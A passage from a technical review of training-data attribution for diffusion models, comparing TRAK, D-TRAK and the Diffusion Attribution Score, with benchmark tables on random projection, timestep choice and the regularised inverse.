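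Later benchmarks make Journey TRAK look weaker than it is. On finished pictures from a CIFAR-2 model, Zheng and colleagues report an LDS of 12.21 per cent for Journey TRAK and 15.87 per cent for the direct adaptation with 100 timesteps. To get one score per training image, they averaged Journey TRAK's scores over 50 generation steps, then tested whether the average predicted the simple loss on the finished picture, which none of the step-specific output functions measures. They also used a single model, although the method was designed to average over many. They ran a removal test at steps 400 and 300, which suits the method better, and used eight models for Journey TRAK. The single-model method described next still had a larger effect in that test.

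### D-TRAK: differentiating something other than the loss

D-TRAK keeps the direct adaptation's formula and changes only the quantity that it differentiates. In place of the simple loss, the standard version uses

average over t and ε of ‖ε_θ(√ᾱₜ · x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε, t)‖²

This quantity is the squared norm of the predicted noise, which is the sum of the squares of the noise values the network outputs. It does not subtract the true noise, so it does not depend on whether the prediction is right.

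Zheng and colleagues compared the two methods on several kinds of model. Their CIFAR-2 contains 5,000 pictures of cars and horses, whereas the original TRAK experiments used cats and dogs. Their version of CelebA contains 5,000 photographs of faces. For ArtBench-2 (5,000 paintings in two styles) and ArtBench-5 (12,500 in five), they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, by training 25.5 million added parameters. For these fine-tuned models, the attribution scores cover only the paintings used in fine-tuning. The table gives the LDS in per cent on generated pictures, with a single model and k = 32,768. The predicted output is the simple loss in every case.

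| Dataset | TRAK, 10 timesteps | D-TRAK, 10 timesteps | TRAK, 100 timesteps | D-TRAK, 100 timesteps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 5.78 | 18.82 | 15.87 | 25.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.20 | 11.05 | 10.33 | 16.11 |
| CelebA | 7.02 | 16.84 | 14.71 | 21.47 |
| ArtBench-2 | 7.78 | 24.16 | 20.02 | 26.53 |
| ArtBench-5 | 8.79 | 21.56 | 19.54 | 23.85 |

D-TRAK is better in every comparison, and with 10 timesteps it beats TRAK with 100. The random error in these figures is mostly below one percentage point, far smaller than the gaps. Zheng and colleagues chose λ for each method by searching for the highest LDS on the same benchmark, so both sets of figures are somewhat higher than a user would get without retrained models to tune on. D-TRAK also does better than TRAK in removal tests.

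The squared norm is not the only quantity that works. With k = 4,096 on generated CIFAR-2 pictures, Zheng and colleagues obtained these LDS values:

| Quantity differentiated | 10 timesteps | 100 timesteps | 1,000 timesteps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple loss (TRAK) | 5.14 | 12.05 | 15.46 |
| Loss with the timestep weights from probability theory | 3.49 | 3.83 | 5.80 |
| Squared norm of the predicted noise | 16.20 | 22.62 | 23.94 |
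| Norm of the predicted noise | 15.75 | 22.44 | 23.82 |
| Sum of the absolute predicted values | 15.10 | 21.99 | 23.78 |
| Mean of the predicted values | 16.76 | 20.82 | 21.48 |
| Largest absolute predicted value | 3.99 | 8.11 | 15.94 |

The weighted loss is the best justified in theory because it is the closest of these quantities to the model's log-probability for the image, but it performs worst with 100 or 1,000 timesteps. The mean of the predicted noise performs much better than either loss, even though it has hardly any meaning for an image.

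Zheng and colleagues also tested how well the scores predict outputs other than the simple loss. When the output was the weighted loss, differentiating the squared norm still worked best, with an LDS of 18.24, against 11.88 for the simple loss and 8.35 for the weighted loss itself. But when the output was the squared norm, every method failed, including D-TRAK, whose LDS was 0.15. The gradient of the squared norm therefore predicts changes in the loss but not in the squared norm itself. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the squared norm may not be well approximated by a sum of contributions from individual training images.

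### The two gradients, and what happens between them

Writing out the gradients shows how closely the two quantities are related. With xₜ for the noisy image and ∇ε_θ for the table of derivatives of every predicted noise value with respect to every parameter, they are

∇(simple loss) = average of 2(ε_θ − ε)ᵀ ∇ε_θ

∇(squared norm) = average of 2ε_θᵀ ∇ε_θ

The gradients of the simple loss and of the squared norm of the network's output are both weighted sums of the rows of ∇ε_θ, which has one row for each predicted value. The simple loss weights each row by the network's error on that value, and the squared norm weights it by the predicted value.

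Suppose an image has only two pixels, the true noise is (1.0, −0.5), and the network predicts (0.9, −0.4). The weights are (−0.2, 0.2) for the simple loss and (1.8, −0.8) for the squared norm. The weights for the loss are small because the prediction is good. They depend on the network's errors, so the two pixels get weights of equal size even though the noise in one is twice as large as in the other.

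Zheng and colleagues then moved gradually from one gradient to the other, using

average of 2(η·ε_θ − (1 − η)·ε)ᵀ ∇ε_θ

for values of η between 0 and 1. At η = 1 this is D-TRAK's gradient. At η = 0.5 it is half the gradient of the simple loss, and the factor of one half makes no difference to the LDS, so this point is ordinary TRAK. At η = 0 only the true noise remains. One might expect the LDS to rise steadily towards D-TRAK, or to peak somewhere in the middle. Instead it was lowest at exactly η = 0.5 and rose in both directions, whether they used 10, 100 or 1,000 timesteps.

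The two-pixel example suggests that both ends do well because they are nearly the same method. At η = 0 the weights are (−2.0, 1.0), close to D-TRAK's (1.8, −0.8) with the signs reversed. Reversing the sign of every gradient doesn't change the scores, because each score multiplies two gradients together. Halfway between the two ends, the predicted noise and the true noise almost cancel, leaving only the network's errors.

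### Explanations for D-TRAK's advantage

Zheng and colleagues conjecture that the gradient of the squared norm retains more of the information in ∇ε_θ. The interpolation fits this well, since performance is worst where the weights nearly cancel. But the small size of the weights cannot be the whole reason for the poor performance, because shrinking every gradient by the same factor would not affect the ranking once λ was adjusted to match. If the conjecture is right, the harm must come from how the errors vary across pixels, images and noise draws. Zheng and colleagues did not test this, and they say they have no satisfactory theoretical explanation.

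They also note a precedent in classifiers, where Park and colleagues had found that TRAK does worse when it differentiates the loss instead of log(p/(1 − p)), even when the scores have to predict the loss. Park and colleagues objected that the loss is too nonlinear to linearise well, and this applies to diffusion models too. Suppose the true noise in a pixel is 1.0 and retraining moves the prediction from 0.9 to 1.0. The squared error falls by 0.01, but the linear estimate is a fall of 0.02. The squared prediction rises by 0.19, which is close to the linear estimate of 0.18.

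Nonlinearity does not explain the whole pattern either. If D-TRAK worked because the squared norm is easier to linearise, its scores should predict the squared norm at least as well as they predict the loss, but they do not predict it at all. The squared norm may vary mostly by chance between retrained models, in which case no method could predict it, but that would not explain why the scores predict the loss. Theory is of little help so far, because the analysis by Tong and colleagues, which found large linearisation errors, covers models with fewer parameters than training examples, whereas the CIFAR-2 model has about 7,000 parameters for every training image.

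Another explanation is random noise in the gradients. Park, Lai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Concept-TRAK* that the noise draw ε enters the simple loss twice, in the noisy image and as the target. This makes the gradient estimates noisy, so they need a lot of averaging. The squared norm has no target, so ε enters it only through the noisy image. Their own method, which attributes a single concept such as a character or a style, removes the randomness altogether by running a deterministic version of the generation process backwards from the clean image to make each noisy one.

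Zheng and colleagues' results partly support this explanation. At k = 4,096, going from 10 to 1,000 timesteps triples TRAK's LDS, from 5.14 to 15.46, and raises D-TRAK's by about half. Averaging over models also helps TRAK more than D-TRAK. With eight models and 100 timesteps, TRAK reaches 26.50 on generated ArtBench-2 pictures, almost level with D-TRAK's 27.20. On CIFAR-2, though, TRAK reaches only 20.67 with eight models, while D-TRAK reaches 27.75. Removing the target also leaves noise in the gradient, because a good network's prediction closely follows the noise draw. The interpolation results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that the target lowers the LDS, since the LDS is higher at η = 0, where the weights consist only of the target.

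### The Diffusion Attribution Score

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Diffusion Attribution Score* that the loss is the wrong quantity to explain. A loss compares a model's prediction with the true noise, so subtracting one model's loss from another's compares their predictions only indirectly. For example, if the true noise in a pixel is 0, and the original model predicts 0.1 while the retrained model predicts −0.1, both have a squared error of 0.01. The loss is unchanged, although the predictions differ by 0.2.

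Their alternative, the Diffusion Attribution Score (DAS), measures the distance between the two predictions directly:

average over t and ε of ‖ε_θ*(xₜ, t) − ε_θ₋ᵢ(xₜ, t)‖²

where θ₋ᵢ are the parameters after retraining without zᵢ. Lin and colleagues derive this from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. To avoid retraining, they linearise the predicted noise instead of the loss, and estimate the parameter change with one Newton step. The squared error is a convex function of the predicted noise with a nonzero second derivative, so this Newton step has a proper curvature matrix, unlike the one in the direct adaptation. After averaging over timesteps and projecting, the score is

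( φ(x)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ · rᵢ / (1 − hᵢ) )²

with gradients of the predicted noise in φ and Φ. The residual rᵢ is the network's error on zᵢ, and 1 − hᵢ is the leverage correction that TRAK leaves out. Because the score is a square, it can show that a training image mattered but not whether it helped or hindered.

Lin and colleagues tested their premise on 60 pairs of pictures from a CIFAR-2 model. Each pair consisted of an original picture and one generated from the same seed by a model retrained without 1,000 randomly chosen images. The pixel distance within each pair had a correlation of 0.257 with the change in loss and 0.485 with the change in predicted noise. In two of the pairs, the loss differed by only 0.0007, the smallest change in the set, while the pixel distances were among the five largest. The change in predicted noise tracks pixel distance better, but it still accounts for less than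 a quarter of the variation between pairs.

DAS also has a higher LDS than D-TRAK. With 100 timesteps, it scores 30.68 against D-TRAK's 25.67 on generated CIFAR-2 images, 23.69 against 16.11 on CIFAR-10, and 32.31 against 26.53 on ArtBench-2. With 10 timesteps, its lead is small on CIFAR-2 (20.88 against 18.82) but larger on ArtBench-2 (30.81 against 24.16).

These results do not establish that direct comparison caused the improvement. The LDS tests use the simple loss as their output, the quantity Lin and colleagues reject. They defend this choice by arguing that the change in loss equals the squared distance between the two predictions plus a cross term, which vanishes if the retrained model is the best possible noise predictor. But if the cross term vanished, the loss would be a good measure and their original objection would fail. The result they rely on holds for an average over all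 images, whereas the LDS tests one image at a time.

Their explanation of D-TRAK has a similar weakness. They say the squared norm works because it removes the influence of the true data from the comparison, but in the interpolation, the version that uses only the true noise also beats the ordinary loss.

It is also unclear which gradient DAS uses in practice. The derivation takes a separate gradient for each value in the predicted noise, and Lin and colleagues criticise D-TRAK for reducing those values to one number. But storing thousands of gradients per image is impractical, and later papers describe the implementation differently. According to *Concept-TRAK*, DAS differentiates a norm of the predicted noise based on absolute values. Liu and colleagues say in one place that it uses the sum of the network's outputs and in another that it differentiates the loss.

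Liu and colleagues' method, published in September 2026, starts from nearly the same target as DAS but derives it from how a diffusion model generates images. The network's output determines how the picture changes at each step, so removing a training image can alter the picture mainly by altering the network's output on noisy versions of the picture. For the kind of model described here, their target reduces to the squared difference between noise predictions. Their derivation also covers newer types of diffusion model, which predict something other than the noise. To make the computation feasible, they differentiate the sum of all the output values. This sum is a constant multiple of the mean that Zheng and colleagues tried in 2023 without a theoretical reason.

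This partly justifies D-TRAK's success. Gradients of the network's output describe how its predictions respond to the parameters, and the loss gradient obscures this response by multiplying it by the network's errors. The justification is only partial because the outputs are summed for convenience, and the sum does not change if one pixel's predicted noise rises and another's falls by the same amount. Liu and colleagues also drop the residual and leverage terms that DAS restores, and report that these terms hardly affect the ranking. If that holds for DAS as well, its advantage over D-TRAK must come from something other than those terms.

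### Choosing timesteps and noise draws

For a fixed number of gradients, using more timesteps works better than using more noise draws per timestep. Zheng and colleagues split 100 gradients per image between timesteps and noise draws in four ways, and measured the LDS on generated CIFAR-2 images. They also compared evenly spaced timesteps with the same number taken from the beginning of the range, where the images have very little noise.

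| Timesteps × noise draws | TRAK, evenly spaced | TRAK, lowest timesteps | D-TRAK, evenly spaced | D-TRAK, lowest timesteps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 9.13 | 4.58 | 22.07 | 19.86 |
| 20 × 5 | 12.14 | 5.30 | 24.39 | 21.26 |
| 50 × 2 | 15.49 | 6.52 | 25.76 | 23.44 |
| 100 × 1 | 16.13 | 8.97 | 26.02 | 25.16 |

TRAK is far more sensitive than D-TRAK to both choices. Its LDS nearly halves when all 100 timesteps come from the low end, while D-TRAK's falls by less than one point. TRAK's sensitivity to spacing is to be expected, because it estimates the simple loss, which weights all 1,000 timesteps equally. The loss at low timesteps measures only how well the model removes faint noise.

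Using more than 100 timesteps brings diminishing returns. In the tests with k = 4,096, going from 100 to 1,000 timesteps takes ten times the computation and raises D-TRAK's LDS from 22.62 to 23.94 and DAS's from 29.58 to 30.58. TRAK's LDS rises more, from 12.05 to 15.46, but is still lower than D-TRAK's with 10 timesteps.

Averaging the gradients over timesteps before scoring can make two images look similar even when their gradients are orthogonal at every timestep. Suppose a generated image has gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) at two timesteps, and a training image has (0, 1) and (1, 0). Their dot product is zero at each timestep, yet both averages are (0.5, 0.5). The original form of DAS avoids this problem by computing a score at every timestep and averaging the scores. That requires a separate matrix inversion for each timestep, so Lin and colleagues average the gradients in practice.

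Liu and colleagues compute a score for each noise draw and then average the scores, using one curvature matrix throughout. They use the same timesteps and noise arrays for every image, training or generated, so that each score compares two images under identical conditions. They adopted this after an earlier study reported that matching timesteps could improve attribution dramatically. D-TRAK and DAS draw the noise independently for each image. *GUDA* (2026), a study of attribution to groups of images, comes closer to Liu and colleagues' approach in its reimplementation of TRAK and D-TRAK, which uses 10 evenly spaced timesteps and a fixed noise seed for each.

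The variation between draws remains a practical limit. *Variance Reduction for Gradients from Diffusion Teachers* (2026), which discusses attribution for video models, identifies this variation as the reason rankings are unstable at a given amount of computation. It proposes dividing the timestep range into bands and sampling from each, and sampling some timesteps more often than others. Evenly spaced timesteps already provide much of the benefit of using bands.

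### The choice of checkpoint

Zheng and colleagues computed scores from checkpoints saved at different points in training. D-TRAK did best with the final checkpoint, while TRAK did better with an earlier one. Lin and colleagues found that DAS also did best with the final checkpoint. On ArtBench-2, TRAK performed about as well as D-TRAK when it used its best checkpoint and 1,000 timesteps.

Part of D-TRAK's lead in the main comparison therefore comes from using the final checkpoint for both methods. This choice is still reasonable, since a user often has only the final model, and finding a better checkpoint requires repeating the attribution many times and checking each result against retrained models. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) also applies TRAK only to the final checkpoint.

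The difference between the methods fits the conjecture about cancellation. As training continues, the network's errors on its training images shrink, and the loss gradient depends increasingly on the errors that remain. The predicted noise does not shrink in this way. Nobody has yet tested this directly, for instance by tracking the two gradients through training.

### Timesteps with large gradients

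Gradients are much larger at some timesteps than at others, which can distort attributions. In *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2024) studied this effect in a version of TracIn, which sums dot products of loss gradients. For each training image, their version uses the timestep at which the image happened to appear in training. On ArtBench-2, gradients tended to be largest at high timesteps, where the images are mostly noise. A training image assigned such a timestep received a large score for almost any generated image.

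To measure the effect, Xie and colleagues took 500 training images with scores close to zero and recomputed their scores at the timestep where each had its largest gradient. The images rose by an average of 4,287 places in a ranking of 10,000. In another experiment, they trained a model on 5,000 photographs of aeroplanes and 200 handwritten zeros. The method often listed zeros among the images most responsible for an aeroplane.

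Xie and colleagues' solution, Diffusion-ReTrac, divides each gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts. The top-ranked training images then differ much more from one picture to another. Among the 160 images obtained by taking the ten highest-scoring for each of 16 pictures, the proportion that were distinct rose from 31 to 96 per cent for a model trained on faces, and from 29 to 81 per cent for ArtBench-2. The attributions therefore became more specific, but not necessarily more accurate, since picking training images at random would also give mostly distinct ones.

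TRAK is less exposed to this problem because it uses the same timesteps for every training image. But timesteps with large gradients still count for more within each average. Liu and colleagues report that, without normalisation, gradients from very noisy images can dominate the result and make the ranking depend on which noise levels the sample contains.

The effect on the LDS appears to be small. When Lin and colleagues rescaled the gradients to even out the timesteps before averaging, D-TRAK's LDS on generated CIFAR-2 pictures rose from 16.20 to 17.09 with 10 timesteps and from 22.62 to 22.92 with 100. DAS improved from 20.01 to 21.24 with 10 timesteps and hardly at all with 100. Zheng and colleagues tried two variants of TRAK that divide each score by a measure of the training image's gradient size. With 100 timesteps, these scored 15.91 and 14.65, compared with 15.87 for TRAK. Both variants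 normalise only after averaging, so they cannot correct an imbalance between timesteps.

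## The random projection: what it preserves and how it is computed

The gradient for one image in the CIFAR-10 model, averaged over timesteps, is a list of 35.7 million derivatives. Zheng and colleagues multiply it by the random matrix P, which leaves 32,768 numbers, about a thousandth as many. Each number is a weighted sum of all 35.7 million derivatives, with one column of P as the weights, so no number in the compressed gradient corresponds to a particular parameter or layer of the network.

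The entries of P are drawn at random, independently of the images and the trained model. In a Gaussian matrix, each entry is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In a Rademacher matrix, each entry is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the projection only adds and subtracts derivatives. Park and colleagues derive TRAK with a Gaussian matrix, and their software offers both kinds. The gradients for the training images and the generated image must be multiplied by the same matrix. With two independent matrices, the dot products of the compressed gradients would be zero on average, however similar the images were.

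### Dot products before and after projection

A small example shows how random weights affect a dot product. The gradients (2, −1, 3) and (1, 2, 1) have a dot product of 2 − 2 + 3 = 3. If we project both onto a single Rademacher column, reversing every sign in the column does not change the product of the two results, so there are only four cases.

| Column of P | First gradient becomes | Second gradient becomes | Product |
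|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| +1, +1, −1 | −2 | 2 | −4 |
| +1, −1, +1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| +1, −1, −1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

None of the columns gives the right answer, but the four products average 12/4 = 3, which is exactly right. The same is true of any two gradients, and of Gaussian columns too. The entries of a column are independent with mean 0, so the terms that mix different parameters cancel on average. The squared entries average 1, which leaves the original dot product. Adding up k columns gives

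average over P of φ(x)ᵀφᵢ = k · g(x)ᵀgᵢ

so dividing by k makes the estimate correct on average.

TRAK's definition omits this division. Without regularisation, the omission makes no difference because the factor k also appears in ΦᵀΦ and cancels. With regularisation, λ must be k times as large to have the same effect, so values of λ from two studies are comparable only if both scaled P the same way.

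A larger k reduces the random error. For two nearly orthogonal gradients, the error in their cosine (the dot product divided by both lengths) has a standard deviation of about 1/√k, which is 0.016 at k = 4,096 and 0.0055 at k = 32,768. Halving the error requires four times as many dimensions. The error does not depend on the number of model parameters.

An error of 0.016 can matter because the cosines that distinguish an influential image from the rest can be small. Most directions in a space with millions of dimensions are nearly orthogonal, and two chosen at random in 35.7 million dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.0002. Gradients from the same network have more in common than random directions do, but their cosines can still be small.

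Suppose a generated picture's gradient has a cosine of 0.02 with one influential training image and exactly 0 with the other 49,999. By chance, about 5,000 of the unrelated images would appear to have a cosine above 0.02 at k = 4,096, but only about seven would at k = 32,768.

Averaging over models also reduces this error, because TRAK draws a new P for each model. For plain dot products, eight models with k = 4,096 should give about the same error as one model with k = 32,768, if the true dot products are similar in all eight.

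### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

The standard deviation describes the error for a typical pair of gradients. A set of 5,000 images has 12.5 million pairs, and some of them will have much larger errors. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which the mathematicians William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss published in 1984, covers all the pairs at once. In a standard version, it is possible to project N points from any number of dimensions down to k while changing every squared distance between them by at most a fraction γ, provided that

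k ≥ 4 ln N / (γ²/2 − γ³/3)

For 5,000 points and a distortion of 10 per cent, the numerator is 4 × 8.52 = 34.1 and the denominator is 0.00467, so k must be about 7,300. The required values of k for other cases are as follows.

| Points | Dimensions for 10% distortion | Dimensions for 5% distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 7,300 | 28,200 |
| 50,000 | 9,300 | 35,800 |
| 100 million | 15,800 | 61,000 |

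The number of parameters, d, does not appear in the formula, so the bound is the same for a model a thousand times larger. The required k grows only logarithmically with the number of images, so multiplying the dataset by 20,000 roughly doubles it. Halving the distortion nearly quadruples k.

This formula guarantees only that a suitable matrix exists. With 5,000 points, the projection needs about 9,300 dimensions instead of 7,300 for a random matrix to be suitable with at least 99 per cent probability.

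The guarantee is also weaker for dot products than for distances. The squared distance between two gradients is the sum of their squared lengths minus twice their dot product, so two orthogonal gradients of length 1 have a squared distance of 2. If projection raises this to 2.2, a 10 per cent distortion, and leaves the lengths unchanged, the dot product goes from 0 to −0.1. That error is five times the size of the cosine of 0.02 in the earlier example. Most pairs will have much smaller errors, but the lemma does not guarantee this.

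Park and colleagues use the lemma in an argument about training. When a model learns by gradient descent with very small steps, its output on an image x changes at the rate

−Σᵢ (∂L/∂f(zᵢ)) · gᵢᵀg(x)

Each training image raises or lowers the output by the dot product of the two gradients, multiplied by a factor that depends on how much changing the output on that image would reduce its loss. The outputs on the training images change by the same formula. Since the gradients enter only through their dot products, projected gradients with nearly the same dot products should give nearly the same course of training. This argument assumes that the gradients stay fixed throughout training, as TRAK does when it linearises the network.

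Later researchers considered this justification too indirect. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) objects that the course of training is only loosely related to influence scores. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the lemma is about distances, whereas an influence score depends on the inverse of a matrix, and projection changes the matrix before the inversion. Inversion can magnify small errors. For example, 0.01 and 0.02 differ by only 0.01, but their inverses, 100 and 50, differ by 50. A value of k that satisfies the lemma therefore does not guarantee accurate TRAK scores.

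### Multiplying by a matrix too large to store

For the CIFAR-10 model with k = 32,768, P has about 1.2 trillion entries. At 32 bits each, they would take up 4.7 terabytes, more than a hundred times the 40 gigabytes of memory on each graphics processor (GPU) that Zheng and colleagues used. Even a Rademacher matrix stored at one bit per entry would take up 146 gigabytes.

One solution is to generate P a few columns at a time, compute the corresponding part of the result, and discard the columns. Park and colleagues' software can do this, but the method is slow because the GPU has to write every entry of P to its main memory and read it back, which takes longer than the arithmetic.

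The faster solution is a custom GPU kernel, a small program written for the graphics processor, which generates each entry of P when it is needed and never stores it. The entries come from a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed, so the kernel can recreate P for every new batch of images. Only the seed and the compressed training gradients need to be saved to attribute more images later.

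The kernel splits each gradient into about 100 blocks, projects them in parallel and adds up the results. It also applies each entry of the projection matrix to a whole batch of gradients before discarding it. Park and colleagues report that the kernel was more than 200 times as fast as generating the matrix in blocks of columns. In their experiments, the projection dimension k could go up to 80,000 without much increase in running time.

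The kernel avoids the memory problem but still performs about 1.2 trillion multiplications per image. For diffusion models, averaging each image's gradients over timesteps before projecting keeps the computation manageable, since the five million gradients for CIFAR-10 then need only 50,000 projections. The original form of DAS would need a projection at every timestep.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues timed TRAK on a similar model with 250 gradients per image and k = 32,768. On a single A100 GPU, processing the gradients of the 50,000 training images took about 15 hours. Inverting the matrix took less than a minute, and scoring 200 generated images took about four minutes.

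### Storage and numerical precision

At 32 bits per number, a compressed gradient with k = 32,768 takes up 131 kilobytes. This is about 43 times as much as the uncompressed CIFAR-10 image it describes, but only a thousandth of the full gradient, which takes up 143 megabytes. The totals for one model are:

| Training images | Full gradients | Compressed, k = 32,768 | Compressed, k = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
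| 5,000 | 714 GB | 0.66 GB | 0.08 GB |
| 50,000 | 7.1 TB | 6.6 GB | 0.82 GB |
| 100 million | 14,300 TB | 13 TB | 1.6 TB |

Averaging over M models multiplies these figures by M. The k-by-k matrix takes up another 4.3 gigabytes at k = 32,768, regardless of the number of images. A program can build this matrix one batch of images at a time, without holding all the compressed gradients in memory at once.

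With 100 million images, reading 13 terabytes for every generated picture would be slow. Choe and colleagues note that storing the projected gradients turns attribution into a search for similar vectors, which database engineers have already worked on extensively. The program can multiply every training gradient by the inverse matrix in advance. To attribute a new picture, it then only has to find the stored vectors whose dot products with the picture's compressed gradient are largest.

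Storing each number in 16 bits, the default in TRAK's software, would halve all these figures. But Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that this setting significantly lowered the LDS of TRAK on a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-2, and some runs produced no valid numbers. They recommend 32 bits for diffusion models and used that setting in all their comparisons. A 16-bit number has only about three significant digits and cannot exceed 65,504, so rounding and overflow are both possible causes.

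Low precision is not always harmful. Mlodozeniec and colleagues' own attribution method, which does not use random projection, stores the gradients of the generated pictures in only 8 bits per number, and this hardly changed how it ranked the training images. The difference is probably because of when the rounding happens. Their method rounds a gradient after multiplying it by the inverse matrix, so the inverse cannot magnify the rounding error. TRAK's 16-bit setting rounds the compressed gradients first and then inverts a matrix built from them.

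### Cheaper projections

The dense projection is a serious obstacle for large language models. Choe and colleagues point out that multiplying by P usually takes more computation than calculating the gradient. For a model with eight billion parameters and k of about 4,000, P would take up 128 terabytes, and each training example's full gradient another 32 gigabytes.

LoGra computes a random projection of the gradient without building the full gradient or a large projection matrix. Most layers multiply an input vector a by a weight matrix. During training, the program also computes a vector b of the derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The gradient for the weight matrix consists of every entry of a multiplied by every entry of b. LoGra projects a and b separately with two small random matrices, then multiplies every entry of one result by every entry of the other. This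 gives the same numbers as projecting the full gradient with one large matrix of a special form.

For example, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. Compressing its gradient to 4,096 numbers with a dense matrix requires about 4.1 billion random entries. LoGra can instead reduce each vector from 1,000 numbers to 64. This also gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers, but requires only 128,000 random entries. For the eight-billion-parameter model, the projection matrices shrink from 128 terabytes to about one gigabyte. However, the entries of the large matrix are no longer independent, so the usual guarantees for random matrices do not apply directly.

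On the language model Llama3-8B-Instruct, LoGra processed data up to 6,500 times as fast as EK-FAC, an earlier influence-function method that approximates the Hessian layer by layer, and used a fifth of the GPU memory. This comparison did not include TRAK. Choe and colleagues tested accuracy on smaller models, using the LDS and a removal test, and report that LoGra was competitive with methods that need more computation. On the large model, they checked whether the highest-scoring training texts resembled the model's output, which is much weaker evidence of accuracy.

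*GraSS* (Hu, Melkonian and colleagues, 2025) reduces the work further by making the projection sparse. Each derivative usually contributes to one randomly chosen result, with a random sign, rather than to all k results as in a dense projection. For the CIFAR-10 diffusion model, this would replace 1.2 trillion multiplications per image with about 36 million additions, a number that doesn't depend on k. Dot products are still correct on average, but the error can be larger when a few derivatives dominate the gradient.

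GraSS also discards most of the derivatives before projecting the rest. The simplest version keeps a random subset. Another learns which parameters to keep by looking for a subset whose gradient dot products correlate well with those of the full gradients. A third, FactGraSS, combines these ideas with LoGra's separate treatment of a and b. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it compressed gradients up to 2.65 times as fast as the previous best method. Hu and colleagues describe its accuracy as competitive on standard tests. On the large model, they too judged accuracy by resemblance.

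Hu and colleagues also say that TRAK's own software uses a fast Johnson–Lindenstrauss transform, which replaces P with a structured matrix and needs far fewer multiplications. Park and colleagues instead describe a dense matrix whose entries the kernel regenerates as it computes the projection.

Both teams measured their main speed-ups on language models, so it is unclear how large the speed-ups would be on diffusion models. LoGra should work in principle, because diffusion models also consist mainly of layers that multiply by a weight matrix. The program would have to project at every timestep instead of once per image, but each projection would take little compute, and the program could then average the projected gradients.

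GraSS may lose some of its speed on diffusion models, because that speed comes partly from skipping the many zeros in a single training example's gradient. Hu and colleagues warn that adding up gradients from different examples destroys this pattern, because the zeros fall in different places. Averaging one image's gradients over 100 timesteps could have the same effect. Mlodozeniec and colleagues had a similar problem with another compression method, which exploits the simple structure of gradients in language models. It worked much less well on a diffusion model, probably because each gradient was an average over many timesteps and noise draws.

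A faster projection also helps less with a diffusion model. When 100 gradients share a single projection, computing the gradients takes up a larger part of the total time. Neither method reduces the storage needed for a given k.

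## The regularised inverse: what it corrects and why it needs a penalty

The simplest way to compare the compressed gradients of a generated picture and a training image would be their dot product, φ(x)ᵀφᵢ. TRAK instead puts the inverse of a k-by-k matrix between the two vectors:

aᵢ(x) = φ(x)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹ φᵢ

The inverse gives less weight to gradient directions that many training images share and more weight to rare ones. The regularisation strength λ controls how far this correction goes.

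### Shared and rare directions

Suppose three training images have compressed gradients (2, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the generated picture's gradient is (1, 1). The dot products are 2, 2 and 1, so the two identical images rank above the third. The matrix ΦᵀΦ has 8 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because the squared first components sum to 4 + 4 + 0 = 8 and the squared second components to 1. Each identical image therefore scores 2/(8 + λ), and the third image scores 1/(1 + λ).

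| λ | Score of each (2, 0) | Score of (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.222 | 0.500 |
| 6 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| 24 | 0.063 | 0.040 |
| 992 | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |

With λ = 0 the order reverses, and the third image scores four times as much as either of the others. At λ = 6 all three tie. Above 6 the order of the dot products returns, and at λ = 992 the first two images each score almost exactly twice as much as the third. A very small λ therefore gives the full correction, and a very large one turns TRAK into a search for similar gradients.

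The full correction makes sense if a score is meant to predict the effect of deleting an image, because deleting one of the identical images still leaves its duplicate in the training data, while the third image has no duplicate.

The same reasoning applies to any number of dimensions. The matrix ΦᵀΦ has k perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors uⱼ, and each has an eigenvalue sⱼ, which is the sum of the squared components of all the training gradients along that direction. The score is

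aᵢ(x) = sum over j of (uⱼᵀφ(x)) · (uⱼᵀφᵢ) / (sⱼ + λ)

Without the denominators, this sum would be the ordinary dot product. When sⱼ is much larger than λ, the denominator is roughly sⱼ, so directions that are strong in the training set count for less. When sⱼ is much smaller, the denominator is roughly λ, so all such directions get about the same weight.

Zheng and colleagues tested the dot product of projected loss gradients as a separate method, which amounts to TRAK with an infinitely large λ. The table gives the LDS in per cent on generated images, with 100 timesteps and one model for both methods.

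| Dataset | Dot product only | TRAK at its best λ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 4.03 | 15.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.85 | 10.33 |
| CelebA | 4.53 | 14.71 |
| ArtBench-2 | 10.23 | 20.02 |
| ArtBench-5 | 8.17 | 19.54 |

The inverse raises the LDS by a factor of between two and almost six. When Zheng and colleagues corrected only for the lengths of the gradients, by dividing each dot product by both lengths, the LDS was 3.92 on CIFAR-2 and 10.71 on ArtBench-2, about the same as with the plain dot product. The improvement must therefore come from reweighting the directions. The inverse made an even larger difference for classifiers, where removing it cut the LDS to about a ninth of its value.

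### Scores as the weights in a sum

TRAK's scores are also the solution to a fitting problem, which makes the role of λ easier to see. Suppose we try to reproduce the generated picture's gradient as a weighted sum of the training gradients, a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + … + a_Nφ_N. TRAK's scores are the weights that minimise

‖φ(x) − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ aᵢ²

The first term measures how far the sum is from its target. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Statisticians call this ridge regression.

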